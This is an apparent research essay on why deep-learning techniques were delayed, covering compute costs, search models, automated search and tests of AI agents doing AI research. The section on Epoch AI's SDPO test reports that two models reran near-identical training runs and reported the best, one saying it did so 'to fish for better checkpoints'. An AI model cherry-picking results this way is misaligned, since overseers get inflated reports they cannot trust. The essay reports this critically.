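If the two lines are extended downward, they meet near 10¹³ FLOP, which this machine could perform in less than two weeks. Taken literally, this means a Transformer would have predicted text no better than an LSTM on a 1991 workstation, and worse in shorter runs. Sanderson and colleagues cite research on speech in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small scales. Someone who had thought of the whole Transformer in 1991 might therefore have tested it fairly and dropped it.

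But the point where the lines meet is a guess. If the difference in slope were 25 percent smaller or larger, the point would move to about 10¹² or 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. The lines must also bend somewhere, because at about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP the Transformer's line predicts a worse result than guessing evenly among the 50,257 pieces of text in the vocabulary. A 1991 researcher would also have built a different network. The smallest models in the experiments had 1.6 million weights, and with 10¹³ FLOP such a model could be trained on only about a million pieces of text. A network with a small vocabulary, or one that processed single letters, might have behaved quite differently.

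The LSTM is also the wrong comparison for 1991, since it wasn't published until 1997. Earlier recurrent networks suffered from the vanishing gradient, and attention might have done better against them on short, artificial tasks that require remembering something from many steps back. The experiments also compare whole architectures, so they don't measure the benefit of adding attention to a recurrent network, which is how Bahdanau and colleagues used it in 2014.

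Missing resources are enough to explain why the Transformer wasn't used as a language model before fast graphics processors, which rules out the difficulty of finding the design as the obstacle in 1991. Whether attention would have paid off on small tasks remains open. The PDP-11 program shows that older computers could run such tests, and someone could still use them to compare attention with the recurrent networks of the time.

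### Which simple fixes would have helped?

Several fixes would have helped on slow machines, and most of them are less famous than attention. One is using different step sizes in different parts of a network. With one step size throughout, the first version of dbrll's program needed 1,500 training steps, or an estimated six and a half hours on the PDP-11. With a separate, hand-tuned step size for each layer, it needed 600 steps and about two and a half hours. Most of the remaining speedup came from rewriting the arithmetic for the machine. Jacobs's rule for separate step sizes dates from 1988.

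Shifting the training images helped a network with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, but it required a longer training run. The evidence for ReLU is weaker. Karpathy's test suggests that it would not have made a small digit reader noticeably more accurate, although he did not report whether it made training faster. His network was also shallow, so we can learn little from it about scaled starting weights or residual connections in the deep networks that need them.

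New methods did improve image recognition at the scale of computing used in 2012. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained published networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Someone with the later designs could therefore have matched AlexNet on a much weaker machine than its inventors used. But by Schmidhuber's rule of thumb, a factor of 44 equals only about eight years of falling computing prices, so a 1990 workstation could not have matched AlexNet even with those designs.

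Layer normalisation may be the best example of a simple fix that came later than it had to. It rescales the values in a layer to a standard spread, using only the current example. Jimmy Ba and colleagues published it in 2016, and in one of their tests it let an LSTM train in about 60 percent of the usual number of steps. The calculation needs no special hardware, and LSTMs had existed since 1997. The same reduction would have cut a five-day training run to about three days, though the effect might have been different on the smaller networks of the 1990s.

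## Did scarce computing power also keep the ideas from being found or believed?

A computer may be fast enough to use an idea but too slow for anyone to find it by trial and error. Finding it takes many runs, most of which fail, and persuading other people may take a larger run than the finder can carry out. For example, the Transformer's inventors estimated that training the base version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the training runs in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 12 times as much, excluding any unpublished experiments.

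### The price of a search

As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, extra compute lets researchers run more experiments to check their ideas, as well as train larger models. A simple model shows how much this could matter. The expected number of discoveries per year is roughly

runs per year × chance that a run contains the idea × chance that its benefit shows.

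LeCun's 1989 digit reader took three days to train on a workstation. Suppose one training run in 1,000 tries a certain useful idea, and half of those runs show a benefit that can be distinguished from chance. Finding the idea would then take 2,000 runs on average, or about 16 years on one workstation. If each run took a minute, the same search would take 33 hours.

Checking that a change helps also takes repeated training runs, because results vary with the random starting weights. Suppose a change removes 10 errors on average, but each run's error count varies with a standard deviation of 10. If a researcher does *n* runs with the change and *n* without it, luck alone makes the two averages differ by about 10√(2/*n*). With eight runs of each kind, this difference is about 5 errors, half the benefit, which makes a fairly convincing test. A benefit of 5 errors would need four times as many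 runs for an equally convincing test.

Some changes help only in combination, as was largely true of good starting weights and momentum. If each of two such changes turns up in one run in 50, both turn up together in one run in 2,500. If each helped on its own, a researcher could keep whichever turned up first and look for the other, and would have both after about 75 runs.

| Task | Runs | At three days each | At one minute each |
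|---|---|---|---|
| Find the idea in the first example | 2,000 | 16 years | 33 hours |
| Check a benefit of 10 errors | 16 | 48 days | 16 minutes |
| Check a benefit of 5 errors | 64 | 6 months | 1 hour |
| Find two changes that help only together | 2,500 | 21 years | 42 hours |

Faster computers eventually stop helping, because someone has to think of each trial, program it and look at the result. A researcher who manages ten trials a day, 250 days a year, needs almost ten months for 2,000 of them. That is 20 times faster than on the 1989 workstation, although each run is 4,320 times faster.

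Reasoning can also reduce the number of runs needed. The rule that starting weights should be about 1/√*n* follows from a few lines of algebra. If an argument like that raises the chance that a run contains the idea from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the search takes 20 runs, or two months on the old workstation, instead of 2,000 runs. Slow computers therefore most hinder the search for ideas that no theory suggests.

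In this model, the difficulty of the search and the lack of resources multiply each other's effects, so an idea could have worked well on a 1989 workstation and still have been very unlikely to be found on one.

### The computers AI researchers had

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI research "marked time" for thirty years. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had the largest computers available. After that, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. They used computers costing a few million dollars in the 1960s, a $100,000 VAX in the early 1980s, and a $10,000 workstation by the mid-1980s, all roughly equally fast. From 1990 the power available to a single program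 doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec's history explains why nobody trained large networks before 1990. It doesn't explain as well why ideas that needed only small experiments took so long. Each run stayed the same size, but cheaper machines let far more people run experiments, so the number of small runs the field could do must have grown enormously.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether it would then be better to fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. In reply, Moravec assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would then get there in year 20. If the same budget paid for 125 researchers with eight times the computing power each, they could do it in year 17, and ten researchers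 with supercomputers could do it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, since "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

Hanson answered that the calculation also needed the number of trials, the cost of each, and how the number of successful trials depends on people and machines. The search model uses the same quantities, and for most ideas they are still guesses.

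Supercomputers existed throughout this period, but AI researchers could seldom use them. According to Moravec's replies to Hanson, almost all the machines were used for designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. A few AI laboratories received a Connection Machine, which had 4,096 small processors. In 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on one, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

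### Why hand-built methods kept winning

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern argues that researchers faced a Catch-22. With the right techniques, someone could have built an impressive neural network on an existing supercomputer years earlier, and its success would have justified further investment. But finding those techniques would have taken many failed attempts on the same expensive machines, so researchers could find them only once computing was cheap enough for repeated failures on almost no budget.

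Small computers also favoured rival methods. When computing power and data are scarce, researchers can get better results by building knowledge of the task into the program, which gwern calls the "sweet shortcut". A method that learns nearly everything from data does badly at this stage, even if it would gain the most from a larger machine. Few people work on it, so it improves slowly and still looks useless.

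The phrase plays on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the machine learning pioneer Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later holds a field back, while general methods such as search and learning keep improving as computers get faster. He says researchers keep choosing built-in knowledge because a typical project ends before computers have improved much. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. General methods eventually won in all four fields, so these examples don't show how often such methods stayed bad despite faster computers.

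Moravec describes the same change in programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS, good programs relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS, and the best later programs learned everything from data.

Computer scientists use the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Until the mid-1990s, for example, AI students usually learned LISP or Prolog, languages that suit logical rules but are clumsy for neural networks. Today, capsule networks, which are designed to recognise objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the chips that make other networks fast. They might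 not succeed even on hardware built for them, and few people will fund the work needed to test this.

The history of digit recognition fits gwern's account less well. Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* reports that LeCun's network had an error rate of 0.95 percent on handwritten digits in 1998, compared with 1.4 percent for support vector machines, a rival method that learns only one layer of weights. At one point LeCun's system read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks had outperformed a rival on a useful task with little computing power, but most machine-learning researchers abandoned them anyway. Hinton and LeCun recall that reviewers routinely rejected papers on neural networks in the early 2000s. LeCun stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*.

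In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* (2012), Hinton says support vector machines also needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. He shows a 1995 bet in which Larry Jackel wagered that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet against this, and also bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. Hinton says both were wrong, because the obstacle was practical.

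Researchers also had a fair reason to doubt neural networks. The networks worked well on digits, but that didn't show they would work on photographs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how they performed poorly when researchers tried them on larger and more complex images.

### Hinton's four reasons

Skynet Today quotes four reasons Hinton later gave for why backpropagation had disappointed people for so long. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. The other two reasons concerned methods rather than resources. Researchers had chosen the starting weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong activation function.

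The numbers are impressions rather than measurements. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton said the computers were thousands of times too slow and the datasets hundreds of times too small. In the abstract of an undated talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed a lack of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, and didn't mention slow computers.

Any such factor depends on the task. AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network, and trained on about 20 times as many images. If the amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to both, each pass through the data took about 20,000 times as much arithmetic, which lies between Hinton's two figures. But the computers of the 1990s were already fast enough to read cheques, so Patrick Winston of MIT overstated the point when he told Discover, in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial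 Brains*, that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up".

More resources and better methods could each partly substitute for the other. Cireşan's digit network of 2010 showed this for resources, and Karpathy's update of the 1989 digit reader showed it for methods.

Scarce computing power also slowed the search for ideas. Skynet Today suggests that the success of graphics processors led people to ask why plain backpropagation had worked so badly, and that this led Glorot and Bengio to study starting weights and activation functions. Researchers could have asked the same question in 1995, but each experiment would have taken far longer.

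### Pictures, graphics cards and programming tools

In 2007, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any before it. It eventually had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, compared with 9,000 images in 101 categories in her earlier collection. Li first planned to hire students to check the images, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that had opened a couple of years earlier, cut the time to two years, even with three people looking at each image.

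According to Understanding AI, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and Li recalls that people "did not believe in data". When she published ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. Data was therefore scarce partly because researchers neglected it, although nobody could have collected so many pictures cheaply before the web.

The graphics processors came from the video-game industry. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use these chips for other calculations. Demand was weak, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. A paper from that year reported that graphics processors could train networks up to 70 times faster than ordinary processors. By Schmidhuber's rule of thumb for computing prices, a 70-fold improvement would otherwise take about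 nine years.

Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, so a large dataset was not enough by itself. In 2012 AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards, won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry. It was the first deep neural network entered in the contest. The win came three years after the data appeared. That delay was short compared with the decades before it, as we would expect if missing resources had been the main obstacle.

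LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method in 1989. People outside AI were responsible for most of what changed afterwards. They made chips faster and disks larger, built the image search that supplied Li's candidate pictures, and set up the marketplace where people checked the labels. It is hard to name a single change within AI research that would have produced AlexNet ten years earlier.

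Programming tools also matter, because they determine how much of a researcher's time each trial takes. Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1* reports LeCun's recollection that using a neural network in the late 1980s meant writing backpropagation in Fortran or C. His group had its own program, SN, which handled the forward run, the backward pass and the weight updates, but others had to write their own from scratch. If each new kind of network takes two weeks to write and debug, a researcher can run about 25 trials a year, however fast the computer is. At that rate, the 2,000 trials in the first example would take 80 years.

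### Could deep learning have come decades earlier?

gwern claims that there is "no alternate history" in which deep learning arrives decades ahead of schedule. On this view, earlier convolutional networks would have sped things up only a little, and backpropagation in the 1950s would have changed almost nothing, because there were no networks worth training with it. The field had plenty of ideas, but it lacked the computing power to sort the good ones from the rubbish.

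The claim holds up well for large-scale image recognition. Moravec puts the fastest supercomputers of 1998 at a few trillion instructions per second, about the peak speed of AlexNet's two graphics cards. Someone could in principle have trained such a network then, 14 years early, on a machine costing tens of millions of dollars, but they would not have had ImageNet. In 1990, supercomputers did about a billion calculations a second, so they would have needed more than five years to do what the two cards did in a day. Later designs need 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, but even with those, matching one day of its training would have taken about 45 days.

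The claim that scarce computing power kept the techniques from being found is less convincing, because several of them, including backpropagation and new activation functions, needed only small runs. Even if each run took twelve days, one 1989 workstation could have tested twenty versions of the improved digit reader in eight months. gwern also cites residual networks from the 1980s that had no effect, but those networks had shortcuts with learned weights, and few were deep enough to need shortcuts.

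Even a technique found early might have changed little. Few people followed up on Amari's small network of the late 1960s. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was then billions of times more expensive than in 2022.

The revival of neural networks could most plausibly have started earlier in speech recognition, because the data already existed. Moravec reports that by 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon had trained a speech recogniser on hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers. The benchmark on which Hinton's students later set a record contained only three hours of speech. Better methods in the 1990s might have kept more people working on neural networks through the years when reviewers were rejecting their papers. That might have brought the revival forward by several years, though hardly by several decades.

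### What recent ideas cost to develop

Barnett has the best available figures on how much compute it takes to develop an idea today. He catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open language models of 2024, and estimated the total compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The table gives some examples, with hardware speed in trillions of operations per second.

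| Innovation | Year | FLOP in published experiments | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many processors | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

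Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these compute the same result more efficiently, so a short test is enough, without training a whole model. But the test may still need a very large machine. A researcher could run experiments on one processor for years without learning whether ZeRO works on hundreds of them.

Among the other innovations, the compute used in published experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Even so, about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight Nvidia H100 processors. Barnett concludes that legal limits on compute probably wouldn't slow research dramatically by themselves.

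These figures leave out failed and unpublished runs, which are the main use of compute in the search model. If researchers used nine times as much compute on failures as on the published experiments, the total would be ten times the published figure. At the growth rate Barnett found, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

On the other hand, researchers may use far more compute than an idea requires because they have it. The published experiments on AdamW took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but trying it on the 1989 digit reader takes only about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, or three days on the original workstation. Comparing eight runs with AdamW and eight without, to check that the gain wasn't luck, would have taken 48 days.

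## How easily can automated search find such ideas?

An automated search shows how many candidates it took to find an idea, which no one recorded for the original discoveries. These counts tend to understate how hard the original search was, because the people who choose the program's building blocks usually know the answer already.

### Programs built from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes the search that started with the least knowledge of machine learning. Each candidate is a short program in three parts. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict turns an input into a guess, and Learn receives the right answer and can change the memory. Each line uses one of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, multiplying or drawing a random number. The list contains no derivatives, so the search has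 to find any gradient calculation itself.

Random programs almost never learn anything. In one of the easiest tasks, a program had to learn to predict a weighted sum of eight inputs. Only about one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-written version of gradient descent. On another very simple task, the figure was one in a trillion. Real and colleagues had made both searches easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each program to match a known solution.

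Testing one such program on 1,000 examples takes about 36,000 operations. A 1990 workstation doing a million operations a second would have needed about four days to test 10 million programs and more than 1,000 years to test a trillion.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, repeatedly copies one of the better ones with a random change, and discards the oldest. On the weighted-sum task it was five times as efficient as random search, and its lead grew on harder tasks. It could beat random search only because some partly correct programs score better than useless ones. Hanson's lock-picker has no such guidance, because he can't tell when a combination is nearly correct.

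### Backpropagation from a short list

Real and colleagues then tested whether evolution could find a neural network. They used a two-layer ReLU network with random weights to generate data, and searched for programs that could reproduce its outputs. When a program had to imitate only one network, it evolved to store that network's weights. When the same program had to work for many different networks, it evolved to learn the weights, with ReLU in its Predict function and a backward pass in its Learn function.

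The evolved method differs slightly from backpropagation. For the first layer, it follows the same steps as the worked example with nine numbers. For the second layer, backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the value of the neuron that feeds into it, but the evolved program uses 1 instead of that value whenever the neuron is active. This shortcut always gives the change the right sign, and it worked well enough for the search to keep it.

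The designers' choices made the search much easier. The data came from a ReLU network, and Predict could use only three operations, one of which takes the larger of two values. Because the memory starts at zero, that operation can compute ReLU in one line. Learn could use eight operations, including one that computes the slope of ReLU, giving 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Predict always had three lines and Learn nine. If each of these 12 lines could have used any of the 58 operations allowed in a later experiment, there would have been about 400 billion times as many possible sequences. Some of the extra sequences would also have worked, so the search time might not have grown by as much. But Rosenblatt and Widrow had no list of eight operations that were guaranteed to be enough.

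The later experiment gave the search much less help. It started from empty programs and looked for ones that could tell apart two classes of real photographs, each reduced to a few numbers. It ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, long enough to try trillions of programs. In 13 of 20 such runs, the best program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best program overall classified 84.1 percent of full-size photographs correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for the network.

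That program contains neither ReLU nor a hidden layer. It makes two noisy copies of the input and multiplies them through a table of weights, which captures combinations of inputs that a weighted sum would miss. It also scales every gradient to the same length and adds up the weights from all the training steps. With a wider choice of operations, the search found a different answer that worked better on these small tasks. Similarly, softsign, ReLU and properly scaled weights all helped in deep networks.

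Success also depended on computing power. In a simpler version of the experiment, none of 100 runs on ten cores beat the two-layer network. With 100 cores, 10 of 100 runs did, and with 1,000 cores, about 16 of 30 did. Anyone who tried the search only on ten cores would have concluded that it doesn't work.

Real and colleagues also measured how often evolution finds a technique when it is useful. They started from a working two-layer network and changed the training conditions.

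| Training condition | Technique that evolved | Runs under this condition | Runs with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80 examples | Random noise added before ReLU | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Only 10 passes through the data | A step size that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The comparisons varied whether the technique helped while keeping the available operations the same. The shrinking step size went from a rare discovery to a certain one, as we would expect of an idea that is easy to find but not useful until a need for it arises.

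This search is a weak test of how easily residual connections can be found. Its programs have no loops, so evolution would have to discover every layer separately, and residual connections matter only in networks with many layers. The search also can't represent batch normalisation, because it handles one example at a time.

### Starting closer to the answer

Designers build much more knowledge into most automated searches. According to Real and colleagues, they usually supply such good building blocks that advanced search methods often do only slightly better than random choice.

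In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le searched for activation functions by combining standard one-input functions. Their best-known result, Swish, multiplies *x* by the sigmoid of *x*. It resembles ReLU but bends smoothly and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The search had rediscovered a function that Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel described a year earlier.

A search of this kind would easily find ReLU. Suppose a researcher has 20 one-input functions, including *x* itself and the constant 0, and ten ways of combining two of them. That gives 4,000 formulas, including ReLU, which is max(*x*, 0). Testing each formula once on LeCun's 1989 digit reader would have taken 33 years at three days per run. On the laptop that Karpathy used in 2022, it would take about four days. But this assumes the researcher has already decided to look for a better activation function and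 has included the maximum among the ten ways of combining functions.

In 2021, David So and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that started from a complete Transformer and changed parts of it. Most of the improvement in the resulting model, Primer, came from two small changes: squaring the output of ReLU, and mixing each word's queries, keys and values with those of the words just before it. At 500 million weights, Primer needed about a quarter of the compute that a standard Transformer needed to reach the same performance, and its advantage grew with scale. A search on much smaller models might have missed part of that benefit.

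In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues searched for new ways to update a network's weights, starting from AdamW. They found Lion, which blends the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign, so every weight moves by the same amount. Rprop had also ignored the size of the gradient 30 years earlier. Chen and colleagues also tried two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Good update rules were therefore rare even though the programs did not have to compute the gradients themselves.

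Primer and Lion show how hard it was to improve on the Transformer and AdamW, which were already good designs, but not how hard it would have been to find those designs in the first place.

### Language models in a speed contest

Language models can propose changes for a reason instead of at random. A popular test is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that developers of leading large models have since adopted some ideas from the contest, such as an optimiser called Muon.

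One version of the contest counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser, the starting weights and a few settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and lowered this version's record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. That is about 170 runs for each step saved.

These agents could look up what other people had tried. The 18 models in a larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, had no internet access. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found the same winning ideas.

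The many rediscoveries do not necessarily mean that the ideas were easy to find, because the models learned from much of the same published work and so were not independent. All the winning ideas resemble methods in that literature. The organisers had also told the models that a better method existed, which real researchers can rarely be sure of.

In this contest, picking out good ideas was much harder than thinking of them, and the models differed most in how well they tested theirs. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after one bad run, or blamed an idea for a crash that their own code had caused. One model, Grok 4.5, twice lost a useful technique through programming errors. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after changing something else. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tried combining two changes that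 each made results worse alone, and some of the pairs helped.

Models can also carry an idea from one area to another. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. In four of five runs, Fable 5 proposed training on small images first and larger ones later, a trick people had used elsewhere but not in that contest. Backpropagation needed the same kind of transfer in the 1960s, from control engineering to neural networks.

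Automated search has progressed quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) found that leading models of 2025 struggled to reproduce known improvements from the nanoGPT contest, even with detailed hints.

### Looking for a method that people had just found

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a more direct test run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose SDPO, a training method recently invented by humans in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

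OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared results after equal training time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had also rerun nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the previous section's example, where the number of errors varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten identical runs will on average have about 15 fewer errors than a typical one, although nothing has improved. A search that accepts such results will collect many ideas that don't work.

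Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Besides knowing the idea, the models had to get it working and recognise that it was worth pursuing. Hinton had the same trouble with backpropagation when he nearly rejected a network that had learned its task.

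The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because SDPO is an invention that succeeded, and nobody knows how many other research teams spent 3,000 hours of computing on a new training method and found nothing. But it also gives them an advantage, since Epoch AI chose a problem that it knew had a good solution, and supplied the starting code and a way to measure success.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more of the choices to the machine. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

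The agents did all the programming without help. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. A second model, tested on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

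Kirgis and colleagues had a sample of only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The study is still the clearest evidence that finding an idea and recognising it are separate problems. The number of candidates a search must generate measures only how hard the idea is to find.

### Models that have not read the answer

A language model asked to invent backpropagation today has already read about it thousands of times. To deal with this, *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms and asks models to solve them. But a model may still recognise the discovery, and whoever writes the puzzle has to know which parts of the problem matter.

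A cleaner method is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Simon Willison reports that its makers want to know whether such models can invent things that came after their cut-off date. They mention that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

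Smaller models have already attempted easier versions. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained on text from before 1900, then trained further to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. It scored 0.58 on its physics test. The score is hard to interpret as a measure of discovery because the test supplies the decisive observations, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many puzzling results mattered.

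Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. According to the page for a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data included some text from after 1900. The score of 0.58 seems to come from that version. Stricter filtering leaves less text to train on, and old text is already scarce. *GPT-1905*, which has a slightly later cut-off, was trained on about 40 billion pieces of text, less than a sixth of what Talkie had.

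Pavel Panchekha objects that, for the most important discoveries, such as calculus or special relativity, scientists at the time could not have written any comprehensible prompt that would have led a model to the answer, because posing the right question was a large part of the work.

The objection is weaker for several of the delayed AI ideas. Widrow's group knew in the early 1960s that it wanted a rule for training several adjustable layers. In 2014 Cho and colleagues measured how badly their translation network handled long sentences, and suspected that the fixed-length vector was the cause. In both cases a researcher could have typed the question into a model. A model trained only on text from before 1960 could attempt Widrow's problem, and one with a 2013 cut-off could attempt Cho's. Running each model many times would give an estimate of how likely a single try is to succeed. The physics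 models can't provide this estimate, because most of them were trained only on text from before anyone had proposed an artificial neuron.

### A five-page proof

In one case from mathematics, nobody could have built the answer into the search, because the invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. It concerns operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another while preserving sums and multiples. For example, one operator turns an endless list of numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*, …) into (0, *a*, *b*, …). Lists that begin with 0 still begin with 0 afterwards, so the operator never moves a vector out of that set, which is called an invariant subspace. The question was whether every operator that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. It was open for Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry,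 with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions.

In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. An internal Claude model had constructed an operator with no such subspace, and the company's researchers checked the argument and improved the presentation. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ["5 pages against a century of research"], 2026). Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, and not just the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians had found counterexamples decades before.

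Experts can therefore miss a short idea for decades. The question was precise and famous, specialists were trying to answer it, and testing an answer took no large dataset or experiment. They may have missed it partly because they were looking for the wrong thing. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had settled the problem for Banach spaces, released a paper arguing that every such operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Someone who believes that will look for a proof rather than a counterexample.

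The length of an answer is a poor guide to how many alternatives there are to search through. A 20-line program that can use any of 58 operations in each line has about 10³⁵ possible sequences, not counting the choice of what each line acts on. A five-page proof can also rest on many pages of earlier work. If this proof needed a recent result, mathematicians were missing another idea for most of the wait, as they were with Jordan's theorem about groups of permutations.

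The case also doesn't show how common such ideas are, since the problem was famous for resisting so many attempts. AI techniques are also harder to check than proofs. A proof checker accepts or rejects an argument outright, while a good training method may look useless because of an unlucky run, a programming error or a model that is too small.

To judge how hard the discovery was, we would need to know how many approaches the model tried. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the problem was easy for that kind of searcher, and human experts were held back by something the model lacked, such as a belief that the answer was yes. If it took a million attempts, the idea was hard to find, and the model succeeded because it could make far more attempts than people can.

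## What do past delays say about ideas still missing?

The delayed ideas are a biased sample, because people remember them partly for being late. Other techniques from the 2010s spread within about a year. Hinton and colleagues described dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, in July 2012, and AlexNet used it when it won the ImageNet contest that autumn. In December 2014 Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam, which combines momentum with RMSProp's separate step sizes for each parameter, and by the end of 2015 researchers were training well-known image generators with it. Batch normalisation appeared in February 2015, and Kaiming He and colleagues used it throughout ResNet ten months later.

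Such quick adoption suggests that by then a technique that clearly worked was unlikely to be neglected for long, but it doesn't show that the ideas were easy to find. Dropout needs little more than backpropagation and random numbers, so someone could have tried it in 1986, 26 years before it appeared. Momentum and separate step sizes were both in print by 1988, 26 years before Adam. Counting from when they became possible, the quickly adopted ideas were nearly as late as the famous ones. Missing resources may explain part of the wait, since dropout mainly prevents overfitting, which is a greater danger in networks with millions of weights.

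### The ideas on no list

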